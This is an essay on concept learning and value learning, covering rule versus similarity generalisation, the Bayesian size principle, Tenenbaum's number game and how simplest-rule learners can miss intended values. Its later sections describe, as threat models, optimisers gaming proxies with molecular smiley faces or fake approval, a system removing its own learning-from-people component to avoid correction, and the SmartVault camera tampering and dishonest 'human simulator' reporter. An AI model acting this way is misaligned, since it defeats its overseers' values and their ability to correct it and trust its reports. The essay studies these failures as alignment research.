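The toy blocks from the first section show why. There are eight kinds of block, and 256 ways to sort them into members and non-members of a concept. For any two kinds, 64 of these concepts include both, 64 include neither, and 128 include just one. So a large red cube and a large red ball get the same classification under 128 concepts, and so do a large red cube and a small blue ball. To judge the first pair more alike, we must give some concepts, such as "red" and "large", more weight than others. This weighting is an inductive bias in the same sense as a preference for short rules, and the designer of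 the distance measure supplies it just as the designer of a code does.

The ambiguity in the labels also affects a similarity learner. Suppose it records whether a number is prime instead of whether it is odd, with the same penalty of 2 for a mismatch. The distances between the seven labelled numbers stay the same, since each number is either both odd and prime or neither. But the positive share for 9, which is odd but not prime, drops from 0.93 to 0.19. The choice between the confounded features is now made in the distance measure, where it may be harder to notice than in a list of hypotheses.

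W. V. Quine agreed with Goodman that logic alone cannot define similarity, but in *Natural Kinds* (1969) he explained why people's judgements of it work as well as they do. Humans are born with a sense of which things are alike, and ancestors whose sense of similarity led to bad predictions tended to die before having children. Shepard and Kannappan similarly suggest that natural selection shaped the psychological map so that kinds of things that matter, such as edible plants, form regions that are not systematically stretched in any direction.

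Quine's answer explains success only on the sort of cases that affected survival, and he did not think the inborn sense of similarity was always right. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, yet zoologists classify it with the kangaroo. Science replaces the first impression with a measure of similarity based on theory. A machine starts without the inborn sense. For outcomes that no human has encountered, people may lack both the sense and the theory.

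Learning can adjust the weights. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that similarity changes with context because people pay more attention to some features than to others, and that a model with adjustable attention can reproduce behaviour that looks rule-based. In the number example, as the penalty for a mismatch between odd and even grows, the positive share approaches 1 for every odd number, however far it is from the examples.

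Shepard and Kannappan simulated a slower kind of adjustment. They taught a small network ten responses in succession, and the positive examples were always the same five neighbouring items in a row of twenty. They then taught it a new response to just one of the five, and its generalisation dropped more steeply at the old boundary than it had before. Learning the earlier concepts had changed which items counted as close. This helps somewhat against Goodman's objection, provided that the earlier concepts have boundaries in the same places as the new one.

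Taylor and colleagues describe evidence that people do not rely on similarity alone. In an experiment by Casale and colleagues, participants learned to sort lines by length and steepness, then sorted lines outside the range they had practised on. They carried over what they had learned when the correct sorting followed a rule that was easy to put into words, but not when the boundary was hard to describe. Later studies found the same failure in macaques and pigeons. Some psychologists dispute that the two kinds of sorting use separate mechanisms.

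The psychologist James Hampton thinks that many everyday concepts rest on similarity, but that abstract, logical and mathematical ones may have a different basis. "Prime" is a clear example, because a number's closeness to a prime on the number line hardly helps in judging whether it is prime. The concept of rights may be another example.

### Sharing human concepts

If people generalise well because they share a sense of what resembles what, a value learner could perhaps acquire the same sense. Kaj Sotala proposed this in a 2015 workshop paper, *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, published the abstract, which starts from the problem that nobody can define well-being or rights explicitly and formally. Sotala suggested that the brain forms concepts using a fairly limited set of mechanisms, and that an AI system with similar mechanisms might form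 similar concepts. A commenter on *My new paper: Concept learning for safe autonomous AI* compared this approach to teaching someone about the moon by pointing at it instead of describing it.

In a follow-up post, *Concept Safety* (2015), Sotala looked for signs that this might happen without much help. Programs that learn to represent words as points in a space put related words near each other, and often place "king" and "queen" in the same relation as "man" and "woman", without being designed to do so. When researchers trained a system to place pictures in such a space, it put pictures of cats roughly near the word "cat", even though its training included no labelled pictures of cats. Sotala acknowledged that this evidence was weak because the word spaces came from human writing and so would reflect human concepts. But he thought that human feedback about good and bad behaviour might have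 a similar hidden structure.

Sotala also suggested checking this by looking for a translation between human brain activity and the internal states of an AI system, or even training the system so that such a translation would work. A study by Shinkareva and colleagues had done something similar across people. Participants in a brain scanner saw the names of tools and dwellings, and also drawings of them. A program learned to tell tools from dwellings using scans of all but one participant reading the words. It could then classify the remaining participant's scans of the drawings better than chance for 8 of the 12 people. Rane, Bruna and colleagues, in *Concept Alignment*, later argued that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

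In the comments under Sotala's post, Houshalter objected that a system could understand "good" and still learn the wrong goal from the labels. It might learn that "good" means whatever the programmer calls good, and then force the programmer to say the word. Kyre replied that the training data could include scenes of torture labelled "bad". Such examples would rule out this reading, but only if someone anticipated it.

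A commenter called orthonormal made what seems to me the more basic objection.

The worry was about outcomes that no human can yet picture, such as those that would need advanced nanotechnology. A system that agrees with humans on every familiar case could still classify these outcomes as either good or not good, and a search for the best outcome is likely to land on one that it has classified wrongly. Orthonormal hoped for a way of choosing models that would exclude such edge cases, but knew of none.

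Sotala thought this was the same problem as one he planned to write about. If a system's concepts have N dimensions and it then discovers another, something can meet all the old criteria and still be unwanted. For example, fencing off a field doesn't settle whether aeroplanes may fly over it. He tentatively suggested that the system should judge the new situation by its old values, as people would. He added that if those values really leave the matter open, many answers are equally good. That last step is doubtful, because the examples can leave open a question that the people who chose them would settle at once, as with the person who has not yet said whether 9 belongs.

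Wei Dai doubted that people know their own values about such exotic outcomes, and warned that a single overconfident mistake by a powerful system could be disastrous. A shared concept space doesn't remove that danger, because even a system that measures similarity as humans do needs a threshold on absolute similarity to detect that a case is far from the positive examples.

### When every measured feature matches

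A similarity threshold can reject an item only if it differs from the positive examples on a feature the learner records. Shepard and Kannappan mention that a plant's hidden genetic makeup may determine whether it is edible or poisonous. Suppose the learner records the colour, shape and size of berries, and a poisonous berry matches an edible one on all three. The distance between them is 0, so their similarity is e^0 = 1, the highest possible value. The poisonous berry therefore passes any threshold that the edible one passes.

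Labelling the poisonous berry "out" does not let the learner tell it from the edible one, because the two examples have identical recorded features. If these are its only examples, every berry of that appearance, edible or poisonous, has a positive share of one half. Changing the weights cannot separate them either, because each weight multiplies a difference in a recorded feature, and here every difference is zero. Someone has to know of a feature that differs between them, such as the result of a chemical test, and add it.

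Counterfeits are rare among berries that turn up by chance, but a system that optimises may produce them. If it scores outcomes by their similarity to the approved ones, the real thing and a perfect imitation get the same score, so the system would favour the imitation if it took even slightly less money or effort.

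## How Bayesian learning combines rules and similarity

Suppose someone has the odd numbers in mind, draws four at random from those below 100, and gets 3, 5, 13 and 19. All four lie between 3 and 19, which would happen only about once in 950 tries. If the person had the odd numbers from 3 to 19 in mind, it would happen every time. A simplest-rule learner does not use this coincidence, because it only checks whether each rule fits the labels, and neither does a learner that measures similarity. A Bayesian learner can count it as evidence if it has information about how the person chose the examples.

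### The size principle

Limit the number example to the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and let |h| be the number of members of hypothesis h. If the person draws an example at random from h, each member comes up with probability 1/|h|. For n independent draws these probabilities multiply, so the examples X have the probability

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)^n

if they all belong to h, and zero if any of them does not. Smaller hypotheses therefore gain on larger ones, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, calls this the size principle.

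By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies this probability by the hypothesis's prior weight, which is 2^(-L(h)) if the prior favours short descriptions. In bits, the total cost of a hypothesis is then

L(h) + n log2|h|

and the hypothesis with the lowest total has the most weight. The second term is the number of bits needed to say which members of h came up. In the minimum description length picture, the receiver no longer has the cases in advance, so the sender must transmit them as well as the rule. Pointing to one number out of nine takes fewer bits than pointing to one out of fifty.

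The rule "odd numbers up to 100" covers 50 numbers, and the narrower rule "odd numbers from 3 to 19" covers 9. Each example therefore favours the narrower rule by log2(50/9), or about 2.5 bits. With the bit lengths used earlier, the narrower rule's two bounds make it 14 bits longer. The last column gives the probability that 99 belongs, assuming these are the only two possible rules.

| Positive examples | Cost of "odd" | Cost of "odd from 3 to 19" | Probability that 99 belongs |
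|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 18 | 0.9999 |
| 4 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 37.9 | 37.0 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 60.4 | 49.7 | 0.0006 |

"Odd" is still the leading hypothesis after four or five examples, but not after six. If the fifth and sixth examples are 9 and 15, they also rule out the primes.

The figure of six examples depends on which other rules the learner considers. "Odd numbers up to 19" has ten members and needs only one bound, so it takes 11 bits to state and overtakes "odd" at the fourth example. "Odd from 3 to 19" excludes just one more number, 1, so it would take 47 examples to make up for the extra bits needed to state the second bound. The size principle works quickly against a rule that is much too broad, but very slowly against one that is slightly too broad.

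Bayesian learning also fixes the worst failure of simplest-rule learning, which is to conclude that everything belongs when all the examples are positive. "Every number is in" might take 1 bit to describe, 3 fewer than "odd", but it has twice as many members, so each odd example counts 1 bit against it. The two rules tie after three odd examples, and from the fourth the learner favours "odd", even if it has seen no even number labelled "out".

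Size alone would be a poor guide for choosing between hypotheses. Tenenbaum mentions the hypothesis "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which fits the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 perfectly. It has four members, whereas there are six powers of two from 2 to 64, so the four examples are about 5 times as likely under it. Nobody would guess it, because its prior probability is too low. Each exception takes 7 bits to specify, and the four examples offset only 2.3 of the total 14 bits. After 24 draws without a 4 or a 32, the evidence would offset all 14, and it would be reasonable to suspect that those numbers really are missing.

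### Averaging over hypotheses

To judge a new case, a Bayesian learner adds up the weights of all the hypotheses that contain the case and divides by the total weight, so it doesn't have to choose a single hypothesis. When many hypotheses have similar weights, the result falls gradually as cases get further from the examples. This looks like a judgement of similarity, even though each hypothesis has a sharp boundary.

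Suppose the learner knows that the concept contains the odd numbers from 1 up to some limit, but not what the limit is. The largest example so far is 19, so the limit could be any odd number from 19 to 99, which gives 41 possible rules. The rules start with equal weights. The table gives the probability that each number belongs to the concept.

| Evidence | 21 | 31 | 41 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
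| 1 random draw | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 4 random draws | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.0004 |
| 20 random draws | 0.15 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Any number of labels for given cases | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

After one draw, the probability falls gradually with distance from 19. After 20 draws, it drops almost immediately, and the learner behaves as though it had adopted the rule "odd numbers up to 19". The learner's method is the same, but the weight has moved from many rules onto one.

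In the last row, the person labels numbers that somebody else supplied, so the 41 rules keep their equal weights.

### The number game

Tenenbaum tested whether people generalise like this. Eight people saw one or more numbers below 100 and were told that these were random examples of the numbers a computer program would accept. They then rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

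Given only the number 16, people rated most numbers about equally likely, with a mild preference for those that resembled it. They rated 8 higher than 9 or 6, which suggests that they noticed powers of two. They also rated 17 higher than 87, so closeness mattered too. Given 60, they rated 50 higher than 51 and 63 higher than 43.

With four examples, people generalised differently depending on the set. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the other powers of two and rejected nearly everything else. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they did the same with multiples of ten, though "multiples of five" and "even numbers" also fit. But 16, 23, 19 and 20 follow no simple rule, and ratings fell with distance from the examples, dropping below one half about 2 or 3 above the largest or below the smallest. Ratings fell similarly after 60, 52, 57 and 55.

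The difference comes from the sizes of the competing hypotheses. Four draws favour the six powers of two over the fifty even numbers by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1, so the powers-of-two rule gets nearly all the weight. For 16, 23, 19 and 20, the best candidates are ranges such as 16 to 23, with eight members, and 15 to 24, with ten. Four draws favour the smaller range by only 2.4 to 1, so many overlapping ranges keep some weight, and averaging over them makes generalisation fall off gradually with distance from the examples.

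Tenenbaum's model had 5,083 hypotheses, consisting of every range of consecutive numbers up to 100 and a short list of mathematical properties. Its predictions matched the ratings with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. Tenenbaum also tested two versions of the model, each with one part removed. The first, without the size principle, rated a number by how many hypotheses contained both that number and all the examples, which is a kind of similarity. It did well with one example, but its predictions did not sharpen with four, and its R² was 0.74. The second kept the size principle but always used the smallest hypothesis that fitted the examples instead of averaging, so when given only 16, it generalised to no other number. Its R² was 0.47.

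The smallest-hypothesis version is nearly the opposite of the simplest-rule learner, which picks the shortest description regardless of the concept's size. The full model needs both preferences because its prior makes arbitrary lists unlikely, while the size principle makes broad rules less likely.

The first experiment had only eight participants, and Tenenbaum's model had two free parameters. But a second experiment, with photographs of objects and made-up words, gave similar results. People who saw one dalmatian labelled "blicket" extended the word in a graded way to other dogs and animals. After three dalmatians they mostly kept to dalmatians, and after three different dogs they kept to dogs. The full model's R² was 0.98, compared with 0.83 and 0.76 for the partial versions.

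Convergence can be slower. Tenenbaum found that it took around 50 examples when the possible concepts were rectangles in a space of continuous features, where every candidate had close neighbours of nearly the same size. A concept such as "a fair division of the work" probably has many close neighbours too.

### When more examples widen a concept

More examples have the opposite effect in Nosofsky's exemplar model, which adds up a new case's similarities to the stored examples. In the earlier number example, the learner accepted odd numbers up to 25 with a similarity threshold of 0.4. If it then stores 7, 11 and 17 as further positive examples, each adds a little to the total and the limit rises to 27, even though all three lie inside the range already covered. A Bayesian learner that treated them as random draws would have become more doubtful about 25.

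Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, tested which of these people do. Earlier studies seemed to support both, but differed in too many ways to compare clearly. The researchers therefore kept the items and answer format the same, and varied whether people saw examples of one category or two. More examples made people generalise more narrowly when they saw one category, but when they saw two, adding examples to one made people extend it towards the other. Neither model naturally predicts both results.

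This suggests that a value learner may need to treat a set of approved outcomes differently from a set that also includes rejected ones. When the data include rejected outcomes, the learner is partly deciding which of two labels fits a new case, whereas with only approved outcomes it has to decide how far approval extends.

### Who picks the examples

The size principle holds if the person draws the examples from the concept, which is called strong sampling. Under weak sampling, cases are chosen independently of the concept and the person only labels them. The number 13 is then equally likely to appear whichever concept the person has in mind, so it does not favour smaller concepts.

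Weak sampling can still teach the learner a great deal, but only cases labelled "out" can provide evidence against broad rules. If the person means the odd numbers from 3 to 19, then 41 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are odd but outside the concept, and seeing any one of them labelled "out" refutes the rule "odd". Five numbers chosen at random from the hundred would include at least one of these about 93 per cent of the time.

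If the person draws negative examples at random from outside the concept, those examples can favour one rule over another even when both rules exclude them. The negative examples in the original seven labels, 4, 14 and 28, are all even. If the person meant the odd numbers from 3 to 19, nearly half of the possible negative examples would be odd, so drawing three even ones would be slightly surprising. This favours "odd" by about 2.6 bits and moves the crossover from six positive examples to seven.

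A learner can be wrong about the sampling in either direction. If examples are drawn at random from the concept, but the learner assumes they were chosen independently of it and then labelled, it ignores evidence and generalises too broadly. The opposite mistake makes it generalise too narrowly. If a person means all odd numbers but only ever sees numbers from 1 to 20, every number they label "in" will be below 20. A learner that assumes these were drawn at random from the concept will soon be confident that 99 is out, even though the person was never shown a number above 20.

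People seem to consider how examples were selected when they generalise. In their third experiment, Hendrickson and colleagues changed what participants believed about the selection, and this changed how extra examples affected generalisation.

The data for a value learner come in several forms, and none of them is a clean case of random drawing.

Demonstrations come closest to being examples drawn from what a person values. A cook who teaches a machine six dishes picks them from the dishes worth serving, so their range is some evidence about what the cook likes. But people demonstrate what is easy to show. If all six are soups because soups are easy to teach, the learner should not conclude that the cook dislikes bread.

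Ratings are mostly weak sampling, because a person scores whatever the system produces rather than choosing the examples. A thousand approvals of ordinary results are therefore not evidence against a rule that would also allow some bizarre one. Evidence against that rule comes only when a rater sees the bizarre result and rejects it, and the system may never produce such a result during training.

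A curated collection falls between the two. Editors select good cases, but only from the material at hand, so the examples are draws from the overlap between the concept and the archive. An outcome that depends on technology nobody had when the editors were working will be missing regardless of its value. A learner that applies the size principle will still treat its absence as evidence against it. That caution may be sensible, since the archive gives no evidence in the outcome's favour either, but the learner hasn't discovered that people would object to it.

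Random drawing also explains why Gold's theorem does not apply to this learner. The theorem's proof relies on a teacher who chooses each example in response to the learner's guesses. A learner that mistook those examples for random draws would be badly misled.

### Concepts without a definite size

The calculation above works because the numbers stop at 100. Without a limit there are infinitely many odd numbers, and they cannot all have the same probability of being drawn. If 1/|h| becomes zero, "all odd numbers" is less probable than any finite list that contains the examples, however many examples there are.

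Choosing a limit avoids this, but the limit affects the answer. If the numbers run to 1,000, "odd" has 500 members and each bound takes about 10 bits to name, so the narrower rule overtakes "odd" at four examples instead of six. With a limit of a million, it overtakes "odd" at three.

Another option is to give the numbers unequal probabilities. Suppose the chance that the person thinks of a number halves for every ten steps up the number line. An infinite concept then has a finite total weight, which replaces |h|. But most of that weight lies among the small numbers, so "odd" is only about 1.6 times as large as "odd from 3 to 19". Each example therefore favours the narrower concept by 0.7 bits, and the crossover moves to the 21st example.

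Nobody has a list of all possible outcomes to count, so a value learner needs some such weighting to compare the sizes of concepts. If it measures concepts by volume in a feature space, stretching one feature relative to the others can change which concept is smaller. The designer also chooses this weighting, which matters most for remote outcomes, where the examples are least informative.

### Are rules and similarity really different?

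Tenenbaum regards rules and similarity as two ends of a continuum. But Hahn and Chater (1998) point out in *Similarity and rules* that both terms are so broad that either seems able to include the other. A procedure for computing similarity is itself a rule, and any rule can serve as a measure of similarity if two things count as alike whenever the rule gives the same answer for both.

Hahn and Chater preserve the distinction between rules and similarity by looking at how a system matches a new case to what it has stored. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" is more abstract than any particular dog, and a case either meets the condition or does not. In a similarity comparison, the stored item is as detailed as the new one, and the match can be partial. The fake measure of similarity does not qualify as similarity because it does not allow partial matches.

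The test does not guarantee that rules and similarity will give different answers. Hahn and Chater give the example of a rule of thumb that a creature belongs to a category if it has at least two of long legs, an angular body and spots. Another system could store a typical member with all three features and accept anything that resembles it closely enough. Both systems would sort every creature the same way. Hahn and Chater argue that they would still differ in how they learn, how easily someone could modify them and how they cope with noise.

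In 2005 the psychologist Emmanuel Pothos drew the opposite conclusion, that rules and similarity differ in how many features a judgement uses. A rule uses one or a few, and overall similarity uses most of them. Nosofsky's model can already move along this scale because its feature weights are adjustable. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) adopt Pothos's account in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*.

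Critics questioned whether Pothos's continuum between rules and similarity reflects anything in the mind. Dominey (2005), in *The discontinuity between rules and similarity*, said Pothos should show a single mechanism that covers the whole continuum. Marcus (2005), in *Opposites detract*, rejected the idea that rules and similarity are opposites, because people may use either or both at once in the same domain. Smith (2005), in *Rule and similarity as prototype concepts*, accepted a continuum but argued that a typical rule, besides involving few features, is explicitly represented and can be put into words.

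Dasgupta and colleagues describe a test that distinguishes rule-based from similarity-based learners by their behaviour. A learner sees a green diamond with the made-up label "dax" and a purple circle labelled "fep", and must classify a green circle. Colour and shape are confounded, so either answer is defensible. The learner then sees a purple diamond labelled "fep". Diamonds now carry both labels, so a rule learner ignores shape, classifies by colour, and calls the green circle a dax. A learner that counts shared features remains undecided, because the purple diamond shares no features with the green circle.

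In their simulations, a linear classifier did equally well on the unseen combination whether training had included no circles or only circles labelled "fep". A Gaussian process, a method that generalises from nearby training cases, did much worse when training had included the "fep" circles than when it had included no circles.

A Bayesian learner could accept or reject the green circle as a dax, depending on the examples it has seen. With few examples and a preference for short rules, it would settle on "green" and accept the circle. But if every dax it sees is a green diamond, and these are random draws, each one adds one bit of evidence for "green diamonds" over "green", because "green diamonds" covers half as many kinds of object. Eventually the learner would reject the green circle.

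Rule-based and similarity-based generalisation can therefore be different mechanisms and still produce patterns of judgement that lie on one scale. The prior, the sampling assumption and the amount of data matter more for predicting what a value learner will accept than whether its method is called rule-based or similarity-based. The mechanism matters when someone needs to correct a mistake, since a person can rewrite a stored rule or remove a misleading example. Hahn and Chater argue that standard neural networks allow neither correction. A network's behaviour may follow a regularity, much as a planet's orbit follows Newton's laws, but the network stores no rule to consult and no past cases to compare.

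## Why the simplest rule can miss the intended value

If a learner wrongly decides that 999 belongs to a concept of numbers, nobody suffers. The worry about simplest-rule learning is that the same kind of mistake about human values could be disastrous. The argument has four premises:

1. The examples leave important features confounded, or never vary them at all.
2. The learner adopts the simplest rule that fits the labels.
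3. That rule leaves out features people care about.
4. A capable optimiser seeks out cases where the rule and the intention part.

If all four are true, a powerful enough system will bring about outcomes that satisfy its rule perfectly and that its trainers would hate.

Soares gives an example that shows how the first three fit together. Suppose the training set contains real cases of happy people, rated highly, and of pointless suffering, rated poorly. Every case involves a living human with a brain, so a learner can't tell from the ratings whether the brain matters. The rules "looks human and proclaims happiness" and "looks human, proclaims happiness and has a brain" both fit the data. A simplest-rule learner drops the extra condition, just as it dropped the bounds from "odd numbers from 3 to 19". A system following the shorter rule might build animatronics, mechanical figures that imitate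 happy people.

A single example of an animatronic figure with a low rating would force the learner to add a condition to its rule. Soares finds it entirely plausible that nobody would think to include such an example, because the point seems too obvious to need one.

The third premise therefore needs less separate support than it seems to. By default, the learner leaves out conditions it doesn't need to fit the examples, so the only thing left to show is that people care about some of those conditions. How many conditions human values need and whether real neural networks prefer short rules are separate questions.

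### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

The best-known dispute about this argument began with *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001). Hibbard rejected controlling machines with laws like Isaac Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent lawyer would look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines the right emotions instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result as the values of more intelligent machines. He also warned against reducing those values to a single number such as average happiness, which a machine might raise by letting unhappy people die.

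Yudkowsky criticised the proposal in a 2006 draft book chapter, asking whether a recogniser trained on smiling faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligence with those values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about this in public emails in June 2006. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. He objected to the comparison with the network in the tank story because he had never proposed using one like it. He had also changed the design in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, with people's agreement as the reward. On a web page, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected more sharply that Yudkowsky's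 system was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

In a reply dated 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished between being able to tell two things apart and classifying them the way someone wants. Any program can tell a photograph of a smiling person from a picture of a smiley, because the pixels differ, but the pixels don't determine whether both should count as good examples of happiness. He then reversed the tank story. If the programmers had wanted to detect cloudy days, and a slightly different algorithm trained on the same pictures had learned to detect tanks, they would have thought that network stupid too.

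In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky gives an example in which the training data are three smiles labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. After the system has grown more capable, it encounters another smile, more cats and frowns, galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. It can classify the molecular faces as smiles or exclude them, and either choice fits every training label. People exclude them because of what they want the machine to do. If the task were sorting artworks, the same people might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is a painted image.

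Yudkowsky argued in his first reply (2006) that trainers would have no chance to correct a system for making molecular faces while correction still worked. A young system can't make molecular faces, so nobody labels one "not a smile". By the time it can, the vast number of tiny smiles it could make outweighs the trainers' frowns. Soares adds that a system that rates animatronics highly may predict that further training would lower that rating and lead to fewer animatronics. If it simply takes the highest-rated action available, it may remove the part of itself that learns from people.

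Hibbard thought the example was unfairly weak. In a message of 7 June 2006, he asked for one in which the system recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human and keeps relearning as people change. Yudkowsky considered these refinements irrelevant. Hibbard made a much better argument in a message of 15 June. He argued that people agree very widely about how to classify things, and could not understand one another otherwise. Nobody thinks a molecular smiley is a human. A system rewarded for agreeing with people would learn this consensus, and greater intelligence would help it do so.

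This answers part of Yudkowsky's case. He had said that a planet-sized network would make the same mistake if given the same examples, but a system that keeps checking its classifications against people's has more information than those examples. It still needs a way to detect agreement, and Yudkowsky had already suggested how that might fail. The system could make tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" In training, the sound of approval always comes from an approving person, so the two are confounded, just as smiles and happiness are.

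The charge of contradiction is weaker, at least against the 2001 design, in which simple machines learn to recognise happiness and engineers later build the result into much cleverer machines. The added intelligence does not improve the concept unless something makes the machine revise it. Hibbard's 2004 design removes this gap between learning the concept and gaining the intelligence.

Hibbard eventually gave up the idea, but for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that the system would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the claim about smiley faces was wrong, but considered it moot. Soares writes that Hibbard has acknowledged the flaw of producing animatronics, which isn't quite accurate. In the failure Hibbard admitted, the system correctly recognises satisfaction in real people, but it has changed those people.

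*Magical Categories* describes how a correctly learned concept can still miss the intended value. Suppose a system that seeks smiles has learned a concept covering exactly the facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the system was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful, Yudkowsky says, it could wire a face into a permanent smile and start making copies. A better smile recogniser would not prevent this, because the faces really would be smiling but would lack the features that made smiles worth having.

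### How search magnifies a small disagreement

An optimiser would favour molecular faces mainly because each one takes so little matter to make. Suppose a system counts smiling faces and has a fixed amount of matter to make them from. The matter in one 70 kg person would make 7 × 10^10 faces of one microgram each. Even if the learned concept gave each face only a millionth of the score of a smiling person, the faces would score 70,000 in total, against 1 for the person.

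By the same arithmetic, the person wins only if each tiny face has a similarity score below about 1.4 × 10^(-11). On Shepard's exponential curve, where similarity is e^(-d), this requires a distance of about 25 from the real thing. On the Gaussian curve, e^(-d²), a distance of 5 is enough, so the choice of curve could determine what a system builds.

Soares describes the possible outcomes along three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that seem happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience comes from one small region, where the objects are about two metres tall and have moral worth because they are people. A system that scores only the number of objects does not favour this region, because the number is highest when the objects are smallest. The smallest objects that can imitate happiness have little or no moral worth.

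Size affects the result even though it isn't part of the score. If the system has a total mass M and uses a mass m for each object, it can make M/m of them. Halving m doubles the count, so the system reduces m to the smallest value that still passes as a happy human shape. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimising it will often set the others "to extreme values", and that people may care about one of those. This doesn't always happen, because an optimiser gains nothing by changing a variable that affects neither the score nor the resources used. But most things people value use up time, energy or matter, so a system whose score omits them can score higher by cutting them.

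Soares compares this to a theorem about linear programming, which means maximising a weighted sum within linear constraints. If the problem has a maximum, it has one at a corner of the permitted region, even if all the familiar cases lie in the middle. The comparison is an intuition about goals in general, and it fails for a goal that levels off. For example, if the goal is to have exactly a hundred smiling people, adding another does not help. Soares mentions systems that optimise less strongly as a promising line of research.

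Search is dangerous even without such extremes. Suppose one in a million ordinary outcomes satisfies the learned rule, violates what people meant, and scores higher than any good outcome. A system that samples outcomes at random and picks the highest-scoring one will choose such an outcome whenever its sample includes one.

| Outcomes examined | Chance of choosing a bad one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
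| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The rule is the same in every row, and testing it on a thousand ordinary outcomes would almost certainly reveal no errors. A more capable optimiser does worse here because it is better at finding high scores.

Only some of a rule's errors lead a search to bad outcomes. If the rule wrongly rejects a good outcome, the system misses an opportunity, but the search doesn't move towards the mistake. If it wrongly accepts bad outcomes that score lower than the best good ones, a thorough search passes over them. The dangerous errors are those that place bad outcomes near the top of the ranking. They may be a tiny share of all errors, and a rule's average accuracy gives almost no information about them.

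Even a weak search can find a solution that nobody considered, by using features that its designers left out of their model. Soares describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and selects designs, to develop an oscillating circuit. On an abstract model of the circuit board with every feature that people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillating circuit. On real hardware, it turned the circuit tracks on the motherboard into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. However, the algorithm's goal was written by hand, so the experiment is not evidence about which rule a value learner would adopt.

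Soares objects that adding a prohibition for each bad outcome as someone thinks of it leaves the system still maximising the count. It moves to the nearest route that nobody has forbidden. If the designers require that the happiness come from real humans, the system might drug people. If they forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. The prohibitions work only if the designers think of every bad route in advance.

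### What the labeller would approve

Even a perfect training set leaves one alternative to the intended value. The labels are the judgements of a person or group, so the hypothesis "an outcome is good if the labeller would approve of it" fits every label. Adding examples of animatronics doesn't refute it, since the labeller rejects those too. This hypothesis differs from the intended value only when the labeller would approve of something by mistake, and the labeller would then give it the wrong label.

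A simplest-rule learner may adopt a hypothesis that refers to a human labeller, even though a full description of the labeller would be extremely long. A capable system may already have a detailed model of people, because predicting what they do requires one. Pointing to that model then takes only a few bits.

Mistakes in the labels give the approval hypothesis a further advantage if they are predictable, for example because the labeller tends to trust confident speakers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Under the minimum description length principle, identifying the 10 errors takes about 78 extra bits if the hypothesis is the intended value. The approval hypothesis already predicts those errors, so it needs no extra bits. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, its advantage grows to about 8,000 bits, so more data of the same quality favours the wrong hypothesis more strongly.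 Random mistakes add the same number of bits to both hypotheses.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine a closely related problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences leave the diamond in place, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond that is gone.

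To forecast a picture that still shows the diamond after it has been stolen, the predictor presumably has to represent the theft somehow. Christiano and colleagues consider training a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply right answers only for events they understand, so the plan is to train the reporter on easy cases and hope that it also answers honestly about hard ones.

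Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. The two give identical answers as long as people understand what happened. When a plan is too subtle for people to follow, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, because a person watching would think so. If a person mislabels a training case, the human simulator copies the mistake and gets the better score.

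Better data can help, up to a point. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a human could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer and is penalised. But a reporter that simulates someone checking all hundred weaknesses still answers correctly. It would fail later, on a trick that no human could think of. Christiano and colleagues consider other ways of improving the data, find a counterexample to each, and conclude that some inductive bias must favour the direct translator.

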